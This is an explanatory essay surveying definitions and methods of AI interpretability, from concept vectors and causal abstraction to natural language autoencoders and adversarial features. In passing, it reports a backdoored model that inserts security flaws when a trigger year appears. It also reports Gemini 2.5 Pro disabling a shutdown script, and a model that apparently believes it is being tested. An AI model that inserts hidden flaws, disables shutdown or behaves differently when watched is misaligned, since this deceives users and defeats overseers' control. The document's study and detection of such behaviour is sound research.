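A list of the concepts active in a model may be a poor translation of what the model is doing. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". An interpreter needs the whole proposition and the system's attitude toward it, because a system might believe that a war has started, aim to start one, or suppose for the sake of argument that one has started.

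Chalmers wants interpretability research to recover an AI's propositional attitudes, the philosophical term for attitudes to propositions, such as belief and desire. His long-term challenge is "thought logging", or building a system that records an AI's most relevant beliefs, goals and probabilities over time. Someone reading the log of a lending system could tell whether the system believed that banks often refuse loans to a certain group or had the goal of bringing about those refusals.

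The proposal resembles an older project in philosophy. In the 1970s, David Lewis imagined trying to find out what a man named Karl believes, wants and means, starting only from the physical facts about him. Lewis wanted to state the content of Karl's beliefs both as Karl would put it and "as we could express it in our language". Donald Davidson had proposed a similar project in which the interpreter could use only Karl's behaviour. Lewis's version corresponds to examining a network's activations and weights, and Davidson's corresponds to studying its inputs and outputs.

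Translation and prediction are also closest here. People predict one another's actions largely by working out what others believe and want, and they can do this in situations they have never seen. If AI systems have states that play similar roles, a correct log of those states should let people predict the systems' actions in the same way.

Whether AI systems have beliefs is controversial, and Chalmers tries not to depend on the answer. A thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal, and we can say this without assuming that it has a mind. He calls such states generalised propositional attitudes. He also thinks researchers may have to replace "belief" and "desire" with more precise categories, so his position allows for concepts that people don't have yet but could learn.

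### Testing whether a concept matters to a model

In 2018, Kim and her colleagues at Google published Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the best-known method for testing a human concept. Kim describes it as a "translator for humans". A user chooses a concept, and TCAV estimates whether a trained model's output is sensitive to it, without retraining the model.

In the cancer example, a doctor may want to know whether the model's output depends on fused glands, a feature specialists look for in a specimen.

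1. The doctor collects perhaps 20 images that show fused glands, along with a set of random images.
2. The researchers run both sets through the model and record the activations in one layer.
3. They train a linear classifier, a simple model that separates the two groups of activations with a flat boundary.
4. They take the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the fused-gland images. This is the concept vector.
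5. For each image in the class they care about, here cancer, they calculate whether the model's cancer output would rise or fall if the activations moved slightly along the concept vector. The result is the image's sensitivity to the concept.
6. The TCAV score is the share of those images with a positive sensitivity.
7. They repeat the procedure with new random images and compare the scores with those of vectors that don't stand for any concept.

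Suppose the layer has only two activations. Two images with fused glands produce (3, 4) and (7, 1), and two random images produce (0, 0) and (4, −3). The boundary that separates the two pairs by the widest margin is perpendicular to the vector v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Both fused-gland images lie 5 units further along v than the random ones.

The sensitivity of an image is the dot product of v and g, where g records how fast the cancer output rises as each activation rises. For g = (2, 1), it is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Four cancer images might give these results:

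| Cancer image | g | Sensitivity to fused glands |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| C | (−1, 2) | 1.0 |
| D | (1, −2) | −1.0 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75. The score depends only on how many images move in the right direction, not on how far they move, so image B contributes as much as image A. A score of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that fused glands account for 75% of the model's decision.

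A high score also means little until the researchers compare it with chance. If g were the same for every image, almost any vector would score either 0 or 1, even one built from meaningless data. The researchers therefore train many vectors for the concept, each with a different random set, and many others to separate random images from other random images. If the concept's scores look like those of the random vectors, they reject the concept. Kim said the answer in that case is effectively "I don't know".

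TCAV can test only concepts that a user thinks of and can illustrate. Pictures of "love", for instance, are hard to collect. Kim told Quanta Magazine that her team was working on a version that finds concepts automatically, but she considered the user's involvement an advantage. When she described TCAV to a doctor who treated diabetic eye disease, the doctor already had many hypotheses about the model and was excited to be able to test them.

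The classifier learns whatever separates the two sets of images, which may not be the concept the user had in mind. If all the fused-gland images came from one laboratory, the vector might represent that laboratory's stain, and the doctor would see it labeled "fused glands". The comparison with random vectors wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the model could be sensitive to the stain.

Researchers can also use a concept vector to change what a model does, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a basic method. Researchers subtract the model's average activations for a set of calm texts from its average for a set of angry ones, then push its activations along the resulting direction to make its output angrier or calmer. If the output becomes angrier, the direction affects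 the model's behaviour, but it might stand for rudeness, or for short sentences with many exclamation marks, rather than anger. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need a more exact claim about what the model computes.

### When a translation is faithful

Causal abstraction is a formal way to make and test such claims. Atticus Geiger, Potts and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). A researcher writes a simple account of how the model reaches its answer and matches each step to a part of the network. The account is faithful if changing each part changes the output as the account predicts.

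Take a network that adds three numbers. A researcher claims that it first adds x and y, stores the result in a certain group of activations, and then adds z:

S = x + y, and output = S + z.

Correct answers don't establish this, because many different procedures give the same total. So the researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3), but replaces the activations that supposedly hold S with the ones the network produced on (4, 5, 9). If the account is right, the stored sum is now 9 instead of 3, and the network should add the remaining 3 and answer 12, which is the wrong total for either input. If it answers 6, the swap made no difference, so the network doesn't use those activations for this calculation.

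An answer of 12 supports the account but doesn't prove it, because the first two numbers add up to the third in both inputs. If the activations stored z instead, the swap would replace 3 with 9 and the network would still answer 12, since 1 + 2 + 9 = 12. A second swap, using activations from (4, 5, 1), distinguishes the two possibilities.

| What the activations actually store | Answer after the swap from (4, 5, 9) | Answer after the swap from (4, 5, 1) |
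|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| z | 12 | 4 |
| y + z | 15 | 7 |
| x + y + z | 18 | 10 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

The general condition covers every such swap. Let N be the network, A the researcher's account, and L the activations matched to S. Call the input that the network is running b and the input that supplies the replacement s. The account is faithful if

τ(N(b, with L taken from s)) = A(b, with S taken from s) for every b and s,

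where τ translates the network's output into the terms of the account. The equation resembles the one that Barbiero and colleagues use for prediction. Theirs compares the model with a person's mental model on ordinary inputs, whereas this one also compares them after someone has interfered with the model's internals. An account could pass the first test and fail the second, as a claim about y + z would for the adding network if it really stored x + y. In practice, researchers can't try every pair of inputs, so they measure how often the prediction comes true on a sample.

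Researchers have used the same logic on large language models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A diagram of the model's internal features suggested that a feature for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the diagram had been wrong, the answer probably would not have changed in this way.

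The experiment has a weakness that the adding network doesn't, because Anthropic's researchers found the features in a substitute network they had trained to imitate Claude in a more readable form. The effect appeared in Claude's own answer, so the test didn't depend wholly on the substitute. But Šekrst and Geld note that the features belong to the substitute and that each diagram took a lot of human work to produce. They consider this kind of intervention the best available standard but doubt that it scales to a model that people use billions of times a day.

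Causal abstraction can show that an account of a network is faithful, but not that anyone can understand it. A network, for example, is a perfectly faithful account of itself. To make the account understandable, its writer has to use variables that people already know, such as "the sum of the first two numbers". The writer also has to keep the mapping between network and account simple, because an unrestricted mapping can fit nearly any network to nearly any account.

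### Written descriptions of single neurons

Describing every part of a large network by hand would take too long, so researchers have asked language models to do it. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model.

In their method, GPT-4 first receives passages of text marked with how strongly a neuron responded to each word, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. A second copy of GPT-4 then receives only the description and new text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each word. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so it is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if they are unrelated.

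For example, GPT-4 might describe a neuron as responding to names of countries. Suppose the neuron's real activations on the words "the", "Kenya", "and" and "France" are 0, 8, 0 and 4, and the activations guessed from this description are 0, 10, 0 and 10. The correlation is about 0.90, a good score. But the description "words that begin with a capital letter" would produce the same guesses and the same score. Only a passage with a capitalized word that isn't a country, such as "Monday", would show which description is right. According to Šekrst and Geld, the OpenAI researchers acknowledged that their score can't distinguish what a neuron does from something merely correlated with it, and that a good description may fail on different text.

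The score measures prediction. Even researchers who want a readable translation test it by how well someone, or in this case a second copy of GPT-4, can use it to predict a neuron's activation. The test doesn't measure how well they can predict what the model will write, so a description can score well even if the neuron has no effect on the model's output.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues showed that an explanation can be readable without being faithful to the model. They replaced the trained weights of language models with random numbers, which erased everything the models had learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both the random and the trained models, had a language model describe the resulting features, and scored the descriptions automatically. The scores were similar for the two kinds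 of model.

The descriptions of the random models' features may have been accurate. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so one feature might respond only to "Tuesday", and a description that mentions Tuesday would predict well when that feature is active. Heap and colleagues suggested that the structure may come from the text and remain after the random weights transform it. If so, the description is right about when the feature is active but doesn't show anything the network has learned, since a random network hasn't been trained.

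This result shows that a high average score isn't evidence that researchers have found out how a trained model works, since they could have got a similar score from an untrained one. The descriptions of trained models may still be correct. A random network is an easy control to run, much like the random vectors in TCAV, and a description method should have to do meaningfully better on the trained model.

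### Written descriptions of whole activations

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe a model's activation as a whole, without first splitting it into neurons or features. Each autoencoder consists of two language models (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). According to Neuronpedia (2026), a site where people can try the tool, earlier researchers had already trained models to put activations into words. The main innovation is that the second model checks the first.

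Both models start as copies of the one under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of an input word and writes four or five short fragments describing it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those fragments and tries to reproduce the original activation. Training rewards the pair when the reproduction is close. This stage needs no human labels, so researchers can train on a very large number of activations.

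The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

If two activations are the single numbers 2 and 6, their mean is 4, and guessing 4 each time gives an average squared error of 4. Reconstructions of 3 and 5 have an average squared error of 1, so the score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. According to Šekrst and Geld, the autoencoders for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8. Some later work rescales all activations to the same length before comparing them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the resulting reward as −2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the original and the reconstruction, so only the direction of the activation matters.

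None of these formulas measures whether the description is true. If the verbaliser wrote "a recipe for bread" whenever the activation came from a text about tax law, the reconstructor could learn the code and the score could be excellent. Šekrst and Geld make this their main objection. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but an incorrect description can contain that information too.

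Because the objective doesn't require readable or meaningful text, Anthropic's researchers first taught the verbaliser to imitate summaries that Claude had written of the text leading up to each activation. During the main training, they penalised it for drifting too far from that style. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, reports that the descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved.

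*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests how much depends on the first precaution. The researchers started some autoencoders with implausible descriptions, such as a claim that a baking recipe is about dogs. If reconstruction favoured true descriptions, training should have corrected these, but it raised their plausibility only from 0.08% to 0.7%. When autoencoders started with plausible descriptions, training lowered plausibility from 21% to 7.6%. The researchers refer to plausibility rather than truth because they can't rule out that an odd description is true of the underlying computation. They caution that the results may not hold at a larger scale, so the results don't refute Anthropic's finding about its own models. But they suggest that any truth in the descriptions comes largely from how the verbaliser starts out, not from the reconstruction score.

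Other evidence is more favourable. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used texts whose writers' characteristics were already known, including blog posts by people in three age groups and English essays by people with nine different native languages. The researchers asked the language model Qwen3-8B to identify these characteristics, either from the text itself or from descriptions of four to eight of its own activations on that text. With almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read the descriptions. The descriptions therefore contain information that the model doesn't readily report when asked. But the verbaliser that wrote them is also a capable language model, and it may have worked out some of the answers from clues in the activations. The result therefore doesn't show that Qwen had drawn the same conclusions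 or that it uses them when it writes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran interventions. At the end of the first line of a couplet, one description indicated that Claude intended to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to Claude's activations. About half the time, Claude then ended the line with "mouse". This is much better evidence than a reconstruction score because it tests whether the description's content affects what the model does.

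In another case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English speakers in another language. Descriptions of the model's internals suggested that it was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt indicated this. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. The readable descriptions served the same purpose as Bob's look at the dataset in Casper's parable, and the researchers used them to find which part of a huge dataset to check.

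Claims about beliefs are the ones Chalmers most wants, and they are the hardest to check. Natural language autoencoders sometimes describe Claude as believing that it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared tests with real use, pushed the model's activations towards and away from this state, and made the test prompts more realistic. Each time, the autoencoder's measure changed as they expected. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but they argue that a state representing artificial prompts or the usual formatting of a benchmark would have behaved the same way. The two readings could be told apart using a genuine request that looks like a benchmark question. A belief about being tested should weaken once other evidence makes clear that the request is real, whereas a state that only tracks formatting should stay as strong as before.

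## Narrower tests: examining the model itself, or informing a person

Some researchers add a condition that is missing from both the broad and translation definitions. The model-internal definition requires a method to explain a model by examining its internal computations, so studying only its data and outputs is not enough. Other researchers count a method as interpretability only if it helps a person do something, such as predict how the model will behave.

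### The case for looking inside

Two models can give the same answers on a test for different reasons. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that one model may have learned a robust method while another relies on a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. Testers can't tell the models apart until they happen to try an input on which their answers differ.

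The survey describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers deliberately created such a problem by training language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. A tester who tried only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, researchers trained simple linear classifiers on the models' activations to detect whether the trigger was present. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, such a classifier would rank the one with the trigger higher more than 99% of the time.

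This is good evidence that a model's internals can reveal what ordinary tests miss. It is weaker evidence for the model-internal definition, because the broad definition accepts the classifier too. A strict version of the model-internal definition may reject the classifier. Barez and colleagues require mechanistic work to examine a model's internals and to establish causes by intervening on them. A classifier that only finds a pattern in the activations doesn't meet the second requirement until someone changes the pattern and checks whether the behaviour changes. Training data attribution, which estimates how a model's output would change without particular training examples, meets neither requirement.

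### Four criteria for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability more strictly, as the study of explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. They describe interpretability in general more broadly, as understanding neural networks by the scientific method. They think the approaches their definition excludes may be useful, and only want researchers to avoid labeling them mechanistic interpretability.

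A model-level explanation is about the neural network alone. In a language model, the network takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). People use a larger system, which also has a procedure for choosing tokens and often has tools such as web search. The criterion excludes explanations of the whole system, including those based on a model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind's explanation of why Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script would not qualify, even though it led the researchers to a change that stopped the behaviour.

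This criterion has the weakest justification of the four. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that researchers could look for causal mechanisms in whole systems, and that the field came to focus on individual models for historical reasons. They also warn that explaining a single model may not explain a system of many interacting agents, just as studying one bird may not explain a flock.

"Ontic" is a philosophical term for what really exists. An ontic explanation refers only to real things, so the criterion excludes useful fictions. Suppose someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. In this explanation each step causes the next, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist.

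Nobody can observe a neural network's features directly, so it is harder to tell which are real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an argument that philosophers use to defend belief in electrons. They argue that if an explanation successfully predicts the activations at every layer, and the activations respond to interventions as expected, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were badly wrong. Researchers would therefore show that an entity is real by successfully predicting the network's internals.

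A causal-mechanistic explanation traces the steps from input to output without gaps. This excludes several common kinds of explanation:

- **Correlations.** Ice cream sales are higher on days with more shark attacks, but neither causes the other.
- **Purposes.** "The heart exists to pump blood" doesn't describe how the valves and muscles do it.
- **General laws.** "All metals expand when heated" doesn't explain how a particular rod gets longer. A causal-mechanistic explanation would be that its atoms vibrate more and move further apart.

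Ayonrinde and Jaburi also exclude concept-based interpretability under this criterion. A TCAV score may show that a model's cancer output is sensitive to fused glands, but it doesn't trace how the network gets from the image to the diagnosis. They exclude Chalmers's proposal to recover a system's beliefs and goals for the same reason. Their definition therefore excludes two of the leading examples of the translation position.

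They don't discuss the last criterion, falsifiability, separately. In the usual sense, an explanation is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. The explanation "This neuron contributes to the model's general grasp of language" would probably fail this test, since it is compatible with almost any result.

### A circuit and a test score

A well-known claim about circuits concerns "induction heads". Attention heads are parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another. Given the text "ABABA", a model can predict that "B" comes next. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a proposed mechanism in which some heads search for an earlier "A" and work together with others that attend to the token after it. The table applies the four criteria to this claim and to the finding that a model scores 85% on a test.

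| Criterion | Induction heads predict the "B" | The model scores 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | Passes, because it concerns parts of the network | Passes for a simple classifier, but usually fails for a chatbot, whose score also depends on its prompts and tools |
| Ontic | Passes if the heads really do what the claim says | Hard to apply, because the score doesn't refer to anything inside the model |
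| Causal-mechanistic | Passes in part | Fails, because the score doesn't show how the model reached any answer |
| Falsifiable | Passes, because disabling the heads should make the model worse at such patterns | Passes, because a second test on similar data could give a very different score |

The induction-head claim passes only in part because, as Saphra and Wiegreffe note, a complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to the earlier tokens to predicting "B". They add that a definition this strict would exclude most early work in mechanistic interpretability.

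Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), uses a more lenient standard. It has a middle grade for an explanation that covers part of a network and could form part of a complete explanation. Grading makes more sense than pass or fail, because induction heads, one of the field's best-known findings, would fit the middle grade but fail a pass-or-fail test.

The criteria may also be too broad. A complete record of a network's calculations for one input seems to pass all four tests, since it has no gaps and refers only to actual weights and activations. Such a record is much like the mammogram explanation that almost nobody could understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the record the "straightforward explanation" and say it typically isn't a good one. So an explanation can be mechanistic in their sense even if nobody learns anything from it.

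### Mechanistic as a method and as a community

Few researchers who call their work "mechanistic" apply criteria like these. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four uses of the term. The narrow technical sense refers to work that discovers causal mechanisms inside a network. The broad technical sense covers any description of a model's internals, with or without evidence about causes. The narrow cultural sense refers to work by a particular community of researchers, and the broad cultural sense covers the whole field of interpretability.

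They explain the cultural senses historically. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his study of circuits in image models from saliency maps, then the dominant method. When the community around this work turned to language models, it met researchers who had been studying their internals since about 2016. The newcomers often came from AI safety and shared their results on forums rather than in journals. The two groups' methods overlapped so much that attempts to separate them led to odd results. A popular guide by Nanda classified activation patching (copying activations from one run of a model into another) as mechanistic. But it classified the paper that Nanda credited for the technique as non-mechanistic.

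The word "mechanistic" in a title may only show which community the researchers belong to, so a reader can't assume that they tested a causal claim.

### What practitioners say they mean

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people from industry and universities who work with language-processing models. Ten took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of any particular output. The same number took explainability to mean explaining a model's outputs. Seven said the two words were interchangeable, so at least two of those seven must also have taken interpretability to mean understanding the model itself.

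The study shows that some people who build these systems use the model-internal sense, but not how common it is. The researchers approached 94 experts, partly through their own contacts, and most didn't take part. All the participants worked on language, and the researchers warn against generalising to other areas. Even if the 15 participants had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from about 40% to 85%. The interviewers also asked participants to distinguish the two terms, which may have encouraged some to separate them more sharply than they normally would.

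In their own work, however, all 15 participants used methods such as SHAP and LIME, which change words in the input and measure how the prediction changes. These methods don't require looking inside the model. Dhaini and colleagues found that 11 of the 15 considered the methods they used insufficient for their goals.

### A mechanism in mathematics

Sharkey and colleagues give a less strict account of work on internals. They distinguish mechanistic interpretability, which aims to explain how a model solves a whole class of problems, from building models that are interpretable by design and from explaining single decisions. Some researchers reverse-engineer a network by dividing it into parts and working out what each does. Others start with a concept and look for the part that represents it. In both cases, Sharkey and colleagues judge understanding of the mechanisms by whether people can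 use it to predict the model's behaviour or achieve other practical goals.

One of the clearest results of reverse engineering is a mechanism that few people would have guessed. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. They found that it used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. On a 12-hour clock, the method works like this:

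1. Each number becomes an angle, with 30° for each hour. So 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine.
2. The network combines them using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Here this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The matching identity for sines gives 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is two o'clock.
3. Each possible answer c gets a score of cos(30° × (9 + 5 − c)). The score is 1 for c = 2 and 0.87 for c = 3, so the network answers 2.

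The real network used a larger clock and several waves at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this result as an example of an explanation that matches a model's internal steps, not just its outputs.

Nobody adds hours this way, so the explanation satisfies the model-internal definition without using the concepts people normally apply to the task. It still fits the translation definition, which allows concepts that a person can learn, because many people learn about sines and cosines at school. The two definitions would classify an explanation differently only if the network used quantities that no person could learn to understand. None of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four criteria mentions a person, although they think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can understand most of what matters in a network.

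The two definitions differ more clearly over evidence. Chalmers accepts an interpretation based only on behaviour if it is in terms people can understand. Such an interpretation does not qualify under the model-internal definition, however clear and accurate it is.

### Enabling a person to reach a goal

Some AI safety researchers have proposed on the Alignment Forum that interpretability methods be described along two dimensions. The first is the method's goal, which may be to predict what a model will do in a new situation, gain assurance that it has a certain property, improve its performance, or fix a fault. The researchers also list persuading someone else that a model has a property, but they warn against this goal because attractive pictures could convince an auditor even if they hardly depend on the model's parameters.

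The second dimension is whether the method enables a person to reach the goal or reaches it directly. An engineer who switches to a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, may get a more accurate model without learning anything about how it works. The optimiser therefore isn't an interpretability method. If the engineer instead discovers that the model relies on a misleading pattern and adds training examples in which the pattern doesn't hold, the model improves because a person learned something about it and acted on it.

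Software that automatically verifies a property of a model is one of the less clear cases, because a person does little beyond deciding which property to check. The researchers are inclined to count this as interpretability. They admit they have worked out the second dimension in less detail than the first, and they aren't sure a strict line would be useful.

Many methods aim to give people a general understanding of a model and don't directly serve any one of these goals. The researchers accept this aim, but they think the only way to check whether the understanding is genuine may be to see what people can do with it. A person can feel they understand a model after looking at a striking picture of its internals and still be wrong about what it will do. The researchers give the Activation Atlas, a visual map of what an image classifier has learned, as a good example. People used it to work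 out which ordinary images they could overlay to make the classifier give a particular wrong answer.

They suggest a similar test for other methods. A person uses the method to study the model, then has to construct inputs that will produce a certain behaviour. The person must do this without access to the model, because otherwise they could find the inputs by trial and error.

Even a test score could meet the requirement that a person learn something, because an engineer who sees a score of 85% might use it to decide to delay a product. The requirement differs from Casper's broad definition mainly when no person is involved. Suppose the hospital's second program, which predicts the cancer classifier's mistakes, automatically discarded the results it predicted were wrong instead of leaving them to a doctor. The program would still satisfy Casper's definition, but nobody would learn anything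 from it.

The definition based on informing a person also differs from the translation definition. If a hospital gives its doctors a table of a classifier's error rates for each laboratory, they can decide which results to check again. They have learned something useful without knowing which concepts the classifier uses. The model-internal definition would exclude the table because no one looked inside the classifier to produce it. But it could include a filter that monitors a model's activations and automatically blocks dangerous code, even if no one ever looked at what the filter had found.

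## Whether a model's concepts can be put into human ones

The main objection to the translation definition is that a model may use patterns that people have no concept for. A researcher who described only what fits human concepts would then leave out part of what produces the model's outputs, and might not notice. The best-known evidence that models use such patterns comes from a 2019 experiment on image classifiers.

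### An experiment with mislabelled images

An attacker can make tiny changes to a photograph of a dog so that a classifier labels it a cat, although a person still sees a dog. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes can contain real information about cats, in a form that people don't notice. Many researchers had previously treated such altered images, called adversarial examples, as malfunctions.

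They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. Take a task with two classes, and let y be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, which means that f tends to be higher for dogs than for cats. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every image:

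average of [ lowest value of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

Suppose a feature that measures snout shape has an average of 0.8, and an attacker who may change each pixel only slightly can lower this by 0.1. The feature is still useful at 0.7. Another feature measures a faint texture and has an average of 0.3, but the same attacker can lower it by 0.5, to −0.2, so the texture now indicates the wrong animal. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature useful but non-robust. Ordinary training adjusts a classifier only to be accurate, so the classifier will learn to use both features.

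To find out whether non-robust features really help with classification, the researchers ran this experiment:

1. They trained a classifier in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "cat" for every dog.
3. They changed the image slightly so that the classifier assigned it to the target class.
4. They labelled the changed image with the target class. To a person, nearly all of these labels look wrong.
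5. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the new classifier scored much higher on normal images than the roughly 10% it would have got by guessing. If the changes were meaningless noise, it should have learned nothing useful about normal images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) got similar results when they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The table gives the accuracy on normal images.

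| Training images | CIFAR-10, 2019 | Restricted ImageNet, 2019 | CIFAR-10, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Changed images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Changed images, target classes set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test. If every training picture of a dog has the label "cat", a classifier that relies on snouts and ears will learn to call dogs cats and get every normal picture of a dog wrong. The new classifier scored 43.7%, so it often followed the pattern people can't see, even though everything they can see pointed to the wrong label.

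Ilyas and colleagues wrote that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, nobody should expect explanations of it to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. An explanation that mentions only a dog's ears and snout would be easy to understand, but it would leave out the features that an attacker can use to make the model classify the dog as a cat.

### What later studies changed

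Part of the 2019 result comes from features that people can recognise. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the changed images also contained faint traces of these robust features. He trained a simple linear model that could use only robust features. After training on the images with random target classes, it classified 23.5% of normal images correctly, well above the 10% expected from guessing. A more powerful model might have found more. After training on the fixed-rule images, it scored only 6.8%, so Goh found no evidence of the same problem there. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed rule partly to deal with this possibility. The 43.7% from the fixed-rule images is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% from the random-class images.

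Some adversarial examples contain no useful information. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed examples that fool one model but don't transfer to others. Crawford and colleagues repeated this by requiring each change to fool one classifier without affecting a group of identically trained classifiers. New classifiers trained on the resulting images scored 11.3% when the target classes were random and 7.8% when they followed a fixed rule, which is about as good as guessing. After the images were slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured, the attacked classifier went back to the correct label in about 86% of cases, whereas ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label about 95% of the time.

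Such bugs were more common when the attacker could change each pixel less. When each pixel could move by up to 3/255 of the brightness range, about 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary classifier hardly affected the other classifiers. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. Crawford and colleagues think bugs and non-robust features probably lie on a continuum.

A bug is an accident of one network and contains no information about cats, so it doesn't require anyone to learn a new concept. But anyone who wants to predict that network's mistakes still has to account for it. Bugs therefore weaken the claim that adversarial examples reveal alien concepts, but they don't make the network any easier to explain completely.

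Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether even the useful patterns should count as features. They trained networks on images that contained only robust or only non-robust features, using four training methods, three of which don't rely on labels. For each method, they divided the network's accuracy by that of a network trained on the original images, and they used the lowest of the four ratios as the score. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of training and carry little information about what an image contains.

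This is a good reason to doubt that the hidden patterns are deep facts about cats and dogs that people have missed. It gives less support to defining interpretability as translation into human concepts, because a classifier trained on labels does use the shortcuts, so a faithful explanation of the classifier has to include them.

People may also be somewhat sensitive to these patterns. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, ran three experiments with nearly 400 participants each. They showed people two almost identical versions of a picture, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat, though often the picture showed something else. People tended to choose the version that classifiers also rated as more cat-like. The effect was small. The estimated bias ranged from about 0.03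 to 0.07, where 0 would mean that the changes to the picture had no influence.

Earlier research on more conspicuous images had given conflicting results. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) found that people could anticipate how a machine would label images designed to fool it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that the agreement fell to near chance once researchers controlled for the choice of images and of possible answers. In one experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues used a stricter control, a second picture with the same change flipped from left to right, and still found the bias. But a person who picks the "right" picture slightly more often than chance, without knowing why, doesn't have a concept of what she is responding to. At most, the result suggests that people have some sensitivity from which they could develop one.

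All of these experiments used image classifiers. They show that a model can rely on patterns people don't recognise, but they give no estimate of how much of a modern language model's behaviour depends on such patterns.

### Understandable rules for invisible patterns

Casper told Filan that the 2019 experiment matters for interpretability because people might not be able to detect everything useful that a model can. If so, insisting on explanations in human terms may involve a basic trade-off. He was thinking of approaches in which a person looks at part of a model and easily describes it in words. Adversarial changes don't suit these approaches because they look like noisy confetti even when exaggerated enough to be visible.

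Filan answered with an analogy from mathematics. A pattern may look random until someone proves a theorem that explains it, and every step of the proof may be easy to follow. A network's strange behaviour might likewise have an explanation made up of intuitive facts. Casper agreed this made sense and said researchers would probably have to change the "primitives", or basic terms, in which they describe networks. For example, they might describe a network in terms of specific adversarial changes, even if each looked like glitter to a person. He assumed this would involve a lot of automation.

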